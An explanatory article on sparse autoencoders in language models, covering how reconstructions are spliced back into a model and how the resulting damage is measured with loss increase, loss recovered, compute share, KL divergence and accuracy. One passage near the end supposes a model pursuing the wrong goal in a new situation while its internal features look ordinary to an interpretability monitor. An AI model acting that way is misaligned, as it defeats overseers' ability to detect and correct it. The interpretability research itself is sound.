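# How Language Models Perform on Activations Reconstructed by Sparse Autoencoders, and How the Features Are Displayed

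## What does it mean to run a language model on reconstructed activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It approximates the vector of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text as a sum of a few learned components, called features, many of which a person can name. To find out how much the approximation loses, researchers put the approximated vectors back into the model while it runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. To find out what a single feature stands for, they use a feature dashboard, a page of examples and statistics.

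### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the description of transformers that best suits SAEs is in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total at any depth, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final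 matrix converts this total into scores for the possible next tokens.

An activation is the vector for one token at one point in this process, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of layer 12's MLP. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in much of the early SAE work, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token. In large models it can have tens of thousands.

Interpreting an activation by looking at its numbers one at a time mostly fails. The individual units inside an MLP are called neurons, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like these is called polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning,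 because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

A likely cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was usually absent, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but features that are rarely present rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these toy results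 carry over to real networks. If they carry over, the meaningful units of an activation are directions that outnumber its dimensions, and researchers must first find them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a cheap method of looking for those directions. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and computes $M$ feature activations, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$:

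$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder builds a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ out of them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the feature activations to zero, and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one feature. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of directions, with the feature activations as weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has a hypothetical example: in the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activation at "me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a playing-sports feature. Nobody supplies these categories. The SAE learns them in training, by minimising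 a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $S$, penalizes the use of many features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

The common variants differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty). TopK keeps the K largest values, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and zeroes it otherwise, with a penalty on the number of active features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum,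 Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

### A reconstruction by hand

This example uses an activation with two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (2.8,\ 4.6)$, and an SAE with four features arranged in two opposed pairs, as in the toy networks. The encoder measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along each feature's direction (the dot product), subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. The decoder's offset is zero.

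| Feature | Direction | Dot product with **x** | Feature activation | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 4 | (3.2, 2.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −5 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Two features are active, so L0 is 2 for this token. The reconstruction is (2.6, 3.2), which differs from the original by (0.2, 1.4), giving a squared error of 0.04 + 1.96 = 2.

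Activations of 5 and 2 instead of 4 and 1 would have rebuilt $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, but they can give a higher loss. If $\lambda$ is 2, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 2 × (5 + 2) = 14, while the faulty one has a loss of 2 + 2 × (4 + 1) = 12, so training pushes the SAE towards the faulty one. Gao and colleagues list this shrinking of all feature activations towards zero among the drawbacks of the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE with the same directions, no subtraction and K = 2 would reconstruct the example exactly. With K = 1, it would keep only feature 1, return (4, 3), and have a squared error of 4.

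Real SAEs are like the K = 1 case because they have too few active features to reach every point in the space. Two active features are enough for a plane, but model activations have thousands of dimensions. A fairly typical L0 is a hundred, and a hundred active features can reach only a hundred-dimensional slice of that space, so some remainder is close to unavoidable.

### Splicing

Splicing means replacing an activation with its reconstruction in the middle of the model's computation. The test goes like this:

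1. Run the unmodified model on a text and record its predictions for every next token.
2. Run it again on the same text, but only as far as layer *l*.
3. Pass the activation at each token through the encoder, then pass the resulting feature activations through the decoder.
4. Overwrite the original activations with the reconstructions.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual to the output.
6. Compare the new predictions with the recorded ones, or compare how well each set predicted the tokens that actually came next.

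In the worked example, the layers after *l* would receive (2.6, 3.2) and could not recover the missing (0.2, 1.4). Later attention blocks move information between tokens, so a bad reconstruction at one token can also worsen predictions at later tokens. Most researchers report the damage as the loss increase, which is the rise in the model's average prediction error when reconstructions replace the original activations.

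The part the SAE misses has a name, the error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write every activation as

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is simply whatever is left over. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M it held between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. Adding it back to the reconstruction restores the original activation, and so the original model, exactly. This is useful in its own right. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes experiments that splice in SAEs with the error term computed once on the original input and then held fixed. The spliced model gives the same outputs as the unmodified one, and the experimenter can alter single features from there without first having broken anything. The splicing test leaves the error term out, so what it measures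 is the harm done by deleting that term.

### What the tester has to choose

The tester must first choose which activations to replace, usually the residual stream, the output of an MLP or the output of an attention block. Replacing the residual stream is the most drastic choice, because everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it. The output of one MLP is usually a small part of that total, so even a poor reconstruction of it leaves most of the stream intact. Lieberum and colleagues give this as the reason that, in Gemma 2, the loss increase was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for the others, even though all three kinds missed roughly the same share of the variance. Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task, where removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model and removing those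 of the MLP and attention blocks did less harm.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to this pattern. Among the SAEs it trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, those for attention in Qwen3-1.7B tended to recover performance worst. However, the two groups define attention output differently. Lieberum and colleagues take the vector before the block's final matrix multiplication, and He and colleagues take it after, so comparing their attention results takes some care.

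The layer where the SAE is placed also matters. Gao and colleagues placed theirs five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features without yet being specialised for next-token prediction.

The score also depends on the text used for evaluation. Lieberum and colleagues scored their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, drawn from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text, and He and colleagues also tested on a held-out part of their training corpus. These scores therefore measure how the SAEs perform on text similar to what they were trained on.

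Many models receive a special marker at the start of every text, and a tester has to decide whether to count that position in the score and whether to overwrite its activation. In GPT-2 small, the activation at the marker is much larger than at any later token, large enough to distort an average. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding markers from the SAEs' training data and from the averaged scores. An SAE that was not trained on the start marker may reconstruct its activation badly, and the error can affect every later token through attention. Overwriting the activation may therefore cause damage that has little to do with the quality of the features.

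### Why run the test, and where it came from

Squared error alone doesn't show whether an SAE has captured what matters to the model. SAEs are ordinarily trained only on activations, without information about which parts the later layers use, so a small error may matter more to the model than a large one. The features could even reflect patterns in the training text that play no role in the model's computation. Splicing the reconstruction into the model tests this directly, because the predictions stay accurate only if the reconstruction keeps what the later layers need. The predictions are also independent evidence, since the SAE was not trained on them.

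The test also gives a rough measure of what an explanation leaves out. If a researcher explains some behaviour entirely in terms of SAE features, the explanation covers only the spliced model. Whatever the original model does better depends on information in the error term, which the explanation omits. Reconstruction error also affects steering. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain how to steer a model by turning up a feature, such as one for cats, decoding, and substituting the result for the original activation. This substitution introduces the reconstruction error as well as the intended change.

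The test is about as old as the use of SAEs on language models. Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* was an early step towards that use. It showed that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover known features from artificial data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), built on that report and moved to real models. Its discussion of limitations briefly mentions splicing. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures prediction error and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. Cunningham and colleagues took this large increase as confirmation that their features failed to capture all the information in the layer. They already suggested training SAEs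 to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations.

A month later, Bricken and colleagues ran the test on a one-layer transformer, replacing the activations of its 512 MLP neurons. An SAE with 4,096 features added 21% as much loss as setting the neurons to zero would have, so it recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They presented these figures as a partial answer to how much of the model their interpretation explained, the question they felt least able to answer, and advised taking them with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain would require more and more of them, and they did not believe that every feature behind the 79% was cleanly interpretable.

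Both papers used the test as a side check. In February 2024, Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom made it the focus of a study. They inserted Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small one layer at a time and recorded how much worse the model performed at different layers and token positions, and whether it could still answer benchmark questions. By August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues were using the increase in loss as their primary measure of how faithful an SAE is, and He and colleagues followed them in 2026.

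## How is the damage measured, and what does each number mean?

Most measures of the damage start from the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 2 nats gives the right token a geometric mean probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, and each additional nat divides that probability by about 2.72. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss in nats, so the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia-70M is a rise in loss of 0.47 nats.

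### Loss increase

The simplest measure of damage is the difference between two losses on the same text:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

The subtraction is necessary because the model has its ordinary loss even when the reconstruction is perfect. Gao and colleagues call the difference "delta cross-entropy", while Delisle and Tan (2026) call it "splice cost" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A difference of zero means that splicing did no harm on average. The difference can be negative if the spliced model predicts the text better than the original did.

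A loss increase of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the right token about 10% less probability than before, again on a geometric average. It is hard to tell from the number alone whether that is a lot, a problem Gao and colleagues raise about all raw loss figures. Researchers therefore usually compare it with the damage from a much cruder intervention.

### Loss recovered

Zero ablation means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. If $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss after that, the loss recovered is

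$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used suite of SAE tests, uses this definition, but reverses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the SAE's reconstruction does as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. Scores can also fall below 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports that an ordinary SAE trained on layer 5 of Pythia-70M did more damage than zeros, and attributes this to that stage of the model rather than to the SAE's design.

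A spliced model can score high on loss recovered and still be much worse than the original, so the score should not be read as a share of the model's ability. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3, and the zero-ablated model 13. The loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%, but the average probability of the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%, which is a severe drop for a language model. The score is high only because the denominator, the gap between the zero-ablated and original losses, is so large. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so the zero-ablated model in this example is worse than uniform guessing. Gao and colleagues make the same objection for the residual stream, where zeros cause such a high loss that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well.

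Real results show the compression. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) gave published SAEs a trainable activation function, trained them further, and reported both measures before and after. One SAE for Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.404 nats and still scored 94.5%. The modified version raised it by 0.187 nats, less than half as much, but scored only three points higher, at 97.5%. For an SAE in Gemma-2-2B, the loss increase fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats, and the score rose from 99.7% to 99.8%.

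The same increase in loss can also give different scores in different models. In the results of Yin and colleagues, one SAE in GPT-2 small and another in Pythia-160M each raised the loss by 0.114 nats, but the GPT-2 SAE scored 98.9% and the Pythia SAE scored 98.5%. Their figures imply that zero ablation raises the loss by roughly 10 nats at the layer they used in GPT-2 small and roughly 7.5 nats in Pythia-160M, so 0.114 nats is a smaller share of that increase in GPT-2 small and the score is higher.

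For SAEs at one layer of one model on one text, the denominator is constant, so loss recovered ranks them from best to worst in exactly the same order as loss increase. Percentages can mislead when someone compares them across models or takes a percentage of a percentage. Mendoza-Smith designed an SAE whose decoder needs far fewer learned numbers, 293 times fewer in the most extreme version for Qwen2.5-3B, and describes that version as retaining 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE. At layer 12, the compact SAE's loss recovered is 0.828 and the ordinary one's is 0.983. The compact SAE therefore causes 17.2% of the loss increase that zero ablation causes, and the ordinary one 1.7%. The 84% figure is arithmetically correct, but few readers would guess from it that the compact SAE raises the loss about ten times as much as the ordinary one.

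The score's meaning also depends on where the SAE sits. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported is a share of what one MLP contributes, whereas a score for the residual stream is measured against removing everything the earlier layers have computed.

### Zero ablation or mean ablation

The main alternative baseline is mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation over some body of text. This is usually gentler, since later layers then receive a vector of roughly the size and direction they normally receive. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, proposes a "performance hit" on this basis:

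$$\text{performance hit} = \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A lower performance hit is better, and one minus the performance hit equals the loss recovered when mean ablation is the baseline. If mean ablation in the example above gave a loss of 8 nats, the performance hit would be 1/6 and the loss recovered would be 83% instead of 91%.

A good argument for the mean baseline is that an SAE with no active features should score zero, since it gives the later layers no information about the text. Such an SAE still outputs its decoder's offset, which may lie close to the average activation. If it does, the SAE would score about zero with a mean baseline, but in the example a zero baseline would give it (13 − 8)/(13 − 2), or 45%. Variance explained, the usual score for the reconstruction itself, already uses the mean as its zero point. *Aligned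 Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, calculates it by dividing the squared error by the activations' squared distance from their mean. The paper uses zero ablation for loss recovered, so its two scores have different zero points.

Mean ablation requires the tester to specify which text supplies the average and whether it includes the unusually large activation at the start marker. Zero ablation requires neither choice and allows comparison with older work. Using the mean also doesn't fully prevent the score from overstating the SAE's quality. If every position in the residual stream holds the same fixed vector, whether zeros or the mean, the later layers receive no information about which tokens the text contains. An SAE can therefore easily beat either baseline while still losing much of the original model's capability.

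### Measuring the damage in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding comparison: how much computation would it take to train an ordinary language model that predicts as well as the spliced one? If $C(L)$ is the compute needed to reach a loss of $L$, the measure is

$$\text{compute share} = \frac{C(L_{\text{spliced}})}{C(L_{\text{original}})}$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports results for GPT-4 with the paper's largest SAE, which has 16 million features, spliced in. The SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against zero ablation. However, the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

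Both figures describe the same loss. They differ so much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss $10^{0.05}$, or about 1.12, times as high. If the original loss is 2 nats, that is a rise of 0.24 nats. With a zero-ablation loss of 13 nats, an SAE that caused this rise would score 97.8%. This score and the tenth of the compute are close to the pair of figures for GPT-4. On the same assumption, the extra nat in the earlier example would be equivalent to cutting compute to about 0.03% of the original, despite a score of 91%.

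The illustration also shows why a loss increase in nats is hard to compare between weak and strong models. Under that law, the same increase is equivalent to a larger cut in compute for a stronger model. A rise from 4.5 to 5 nats is equivalent to cutting compute to 12% of its original amount, while a rise from 1.5 to 2 nats is equivalent to cutting it to 0.3%.

The compute share can be hard to estimate because it requires a family of smaller models or a reliable curve of loss against compute, and SAE researchers often have neither. Small errors in that curve also become large errors in the estimate. The measure matches models only on average loss, so the spliced GPT-4 may get different facts right and make different mistakes than a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A compute share of 10% also doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of the features.

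*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also reports this measure, under the name "Pretraining Compute Recovered". Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no other work that reports it besides that of Gao and colleagues. Their model was much smaller than GPT-4, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Instead of an SAE, they used a method that splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each token. They then ran the model with the less important pieces wholly or partly removed, and found the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss.

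| What remains of the model | Loss (nats) | Loss increase | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

If zero ablation raised this model's loss by 10 nats, loss recovered would be between 96.9% and 100% in every row, although the compute figures range from 8% to 100%.

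Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because their method replaces the weights of the whole model, while the SAE replaced the activations of one layer. They note in a footnote that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency, which may be false. They also use the model's own training curve, which tends to give a higher percentage because a model of another size might reach the same loss with less compute.

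The 10% figure is a single measurement from one SAE at one layer of a model that is now several generations old. There seems to be no equivalent figure for SAEs in newer large models, and later work mostly quotes the old one. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), for example, cites it to show that splicing degrades performance.

### KL divergence

All the measures so far depend on the probability of one token at each position, the one that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the spliced model gives it $q_i$, then

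$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and the tester averages this over all positions. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative. It has no upper limit. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces that their method had judged unimportant, the KL rose from 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the search to 40 after 320.

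An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how KL and the loss increase can differ. The last column gives the loss increase at this position, $\ln(p_i/q_i)$, for each possible next token.

| Token | Original | Spliced | Loss increase if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

If A comes next, the loss increase is 0, so the reconstruction looks perfect by that measure. The KL divergence is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.42 nats, whichever token comes next.

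Forum discussions of SAEs sometimes treat the two measures as equivalent. They are equal on average under one condition, which is easy to derive. Let $r_i$ be the true probability that token $i$ follows in this context. The expected loss increase is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] = \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the formula for KL with $r_i$ in place of the first $p_i$. Subtracting one from the other gives

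$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta L] = \sum_i (p_i - r_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The difference is zero if the original model's predictions match the distribution of the data, so that $p_i = r_i$ for every token. In the example, the KL is 0.42 nats whatever the true probabilities are, but the expected loss increase depends on them. It is 0.42 nats if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), 0 if they are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and −0.42 if they are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), because in that last case the splice happens to correct the model's predictions.

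Over a large body of text, the averages agree under a weaker condition, that the original model's errors have no systematic relation to the direction in which splicing shifts its predictions. Pretraining pushes a model towards the distribution of its training text, so the two averages should often be close when the evaluation text is similar to the training text. There is less reason to expect this for a chat model, which is later trained to do something other than predict ordinary text.

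KL also requires less text than the loss increase. In the example, the loss increase at one position may be 0, +1.39 or −1.39, and only an average over many positions is stable. KL gives 0.42 from a single position, so it shows more clearly which positions are damaged most.

### Which of the two is the better target?

Those who favour KL argue that an SAE is meant to explain what the model does, so a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. In the table above, the original model would produce token B 40% of the time when generating text, and the spliced one 10% of the time. That difference matters to someone who wants to understand the model's output. Loss increase can also hide damage because an improvement at one position offsets a deterioration at another.

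Other researchers doubt that an SAE should reproduce every detail of the distribution. Some of the differences in probability among wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation, and smoothing them away is arguably not a flaw. But if the spliced model gives the correct token much less probability than the original model does, the SAE has probably dropped something real. On this view, the loss is useful because it picks out the changes that affect accuracy. However, it may barely change when the original model gives high probability to one wrong token and the spliced model gives high probability to a different wrong token, even though a researcher might want to explain that mistake.

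KL weights each token by its original probability, which seems to weaken the noise objection. Halving the probability of a token that had 0.1% adds only 0.0007 nats, before counting any token whose probability rises in exchange. Large contributions come mostly from tokens that had substantial probability in the original model. KL is therefore the better measure of how completely an SAE accounts for a model's behaviour, though the loss increase more directly measures how much predictive ability survives.

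The choice between cross-entropy and KL may often make little difference in practice. Gao and colleagues found that both measures followed a clean power law in the squared reconstruction error when they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one damaged the model's performance. They found that the most important features tended not to reappear when they retrained the SAE from a different random start, whether they measured the damage by cross-entropy or by KL.

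### Correct answers and benchmark accuracy

Average loss on ordinary text says little about any particular skill, since most tokens in a text have nothing to do with it. For a specific task, a tester can take prompts with a known correct answer $a$ and measure the change in its log-probability:

$$\Delta \log p = \ln p_{\text{spliced}}(a \mid \text{prompt}) - \ln p_{\text{original}}(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

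For a one-token answer, the change in the correct answer's log-probability is the loss increase at that position with the sign reversed, so a negative value means harm. For a longer answer, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Like the loss, this measure does not capture how the remaining probability moves among the wrong answers.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right, and the damage is the drop from the original model's accuracy to the spliced model's:

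$$\Delta \text{accuracy} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{spliced}}$$

On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is usually the option with the highest probability. Accuracy is easy to understand and close to what users care about, but it changes only when the right option becomes or stops being the most probable. If the right option's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and is still the highest, accuracy stays the same even though the log-probability has dropped by 0.59 nats. A smaller drop of 0.11 nats, from 0.40 to 0.36, makes the answer wrong if another option stays at 0.38.

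On a test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% removes 10 of the 45 points that the model had above chance, or 22% of them. A small drop may also be random noise, since with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.4 points. Accuracy can also stay the same if splicing makes some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right.

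SAE papers also often report probing accuracy, which is easy to confuse with this kind of accuracy. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues train a small classifier on feature activations, for example to recognise a person's profession from a biography, and measure its accuracy. The result shows what information the features contain, and the test involves no splicing.

### What researchers report

SAEBench uses loss recovered with zero ablation as its main measure of damage. Its code also calculates the KL divergence, which Karvonen and colleagues list among several other "convenient metrics". The standard test covers 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and leaves out start, end and padding markers.

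That default has shaped the work of 2026. *Aligned Training* reports variance explained and loss recovered, with the SAEBench formula. Mendoza-Smith's only measure of the model's output is loss recovered. Yin and colleagues follow the SAEBench protocol but report the loss increase beside the score. Delisle and Tan use the loss increase for whole SAEs and for single features. Bushnaq and colleagues, working outside the SAE tradition, report the loss itself, KL and the compute figure.

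Loss recovered is a poor guide to the size of the damage, but that does not make it unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested which SAEBench metrics could distinguish four slightly different variants of one SAE design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of the 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were the core reconstruction metrics. Most of the other metrics varied more between random starts, or between snapshots of one training run, than between variants.

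Reporting the original, spliced and zero-ablated losses remedies the poor scaling and takes little extra work, because computing loss recovered already requires all three. With these losses, a reader can calculate the loss increase and, given a suitable curve, estimate the compute share, which isn't possible from the percentage alone.

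## How much performance does one spliced autoencoder cost?

On ordinary text, a good SAE in the residual stream of a modern model usually raises the loss by a few hundredths to a few tenths of a nat. Yin and colleagues measured 0.03 nats in Gemma-2-2B, and a November 2026 comparison of nine models found about 0.08 to 0.24 nats. After an increase of about 0.1 nats, a model can still answer most of the questions it answered before. In other conditions, a single splice leaves a model unable to answer anything. The outcome depends on the length and kind of text, the layer, and how many features the SAE may use.

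### GPT-2 small beyond the SAE's training length

Anders and Bloom saw both outcomes in the same model in February 2024, in the first systematic study of the question. They used Bloom's residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, which have about 24,000 features each. Bloom had trained them on 128-token passages of OpenWebText. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens at a time, so they ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through it in passages of that length. They replaced one layer's activations at a time with the SAE's reconstruction, and recorded the loss increase, reconstruction error and number of active features at each position in the passage.

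All of these measures stayed within a reasonable range up to position 128, then rose steeply. At later positions, the SAEs activated far more features than they had in training but reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the model's predictions got worse too. The SAEs at roughly layers 1 to 4 performed worst. The SAE nearest the output was reliable until about position 200, while the one at the model's input was reliable only up to the training length.

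A single average would have hidden this pattern. An average over a whole 1,024-token passage would mostly reflect the failure, because seven eighths of the positions come after the first 128. The failure would not show up at all in an average over the first 128 tokens, so the standard SAEBench test, which uses 128-token sequences, could not detect this kind of failure.

Anders and Bloom found that activations late in a passage were very slightly smaller than early ones, so the cause is probably not that unusually large vectors are hard to reconstruct. The way GPT-2 encodes position is a more likely cause. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and an SAE trained on 128-token passages was not trained on the vectors for positions 129 to 1,024. This is almost certainly the explanation at the model's input, where the activation is just the token's embedding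 plus the position vector, and the tokens themselves are no different later in a passage. It is less convincing deeper in the model, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them. A direct test would be to leave the position vector out of the SAE's input and add it back to the reconstruction.

### Are long passages just unfamiliar to the SAE?

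A more general interpretation is that SAEs fail on any input that differs from their training data, long passages being one example. If so, SAEs would be least reliable in rare circumstances, which would seriously limit their use for catching a model that misbehaves in those circumstances.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, provide some support for it. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on simple children's stories without typos, trained SAEs on its activations, and then added typos to the test stories. When every word had a typo, the SAE at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more distinct features than on clean text. Typos also activated extra features in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Unfamiliar inputs often raised the reconstruction error as well.

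Neither the small model nor its SAE had been trained on misspelled stories, so the extra features may accurately reflect how the misspellings disrupted the model itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5% of the words in test questions cut the unmodified model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. By contrast, GPT-2 small was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and works well at position 500, which was outside only the SAE's training range. Anders and Bloom's result is therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in SAEs.

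The same result can also be read favourably. The SAE did well within the range of its training data and, at the late layers, somewhat beyond it. Strange behaviour also need not involve strange activations. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation may be using its usual internal features, in which case its activations would resemble those the SAE was trained on. The GPT-2 results don't settle this, since they concern only the length of the text.

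Training on longer passages seems to remove the problem. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position over 1,024 tokens in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and found no sudden rise. For the residual stream, the error increased quickly over the first few tokens, then more and more slowly. For attention outputs it was essentially flat after 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. The loss increase was too noisy to show much, although it seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens. Gemma 2 also differs from GPT-2 in handling position inside its attention blocks, so the SAE has no position vector in the residual stream to reconstruct.

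### Two reading tests with opposite results

Anders and Bloom then tested the spliced GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, which requires the model to predict the last word of a short passage. The unmodified model got 26.6% right. Splicing an autoencoder into an early layer barely lowered this figure, but splicing one into a late layer lowered it appreciably.

The second test was the common-noun part of the Children's Book Test, which gives the model twenty sentences of a story and then a sentence with a missing word. On 1,000 of these questions the unmodified model scored 41.9%. Splicing an autoencoder into an early layer reduced accuracy on this test to about 0%, while splicing one into a later layer preserved about two thirds of the original accuracy.

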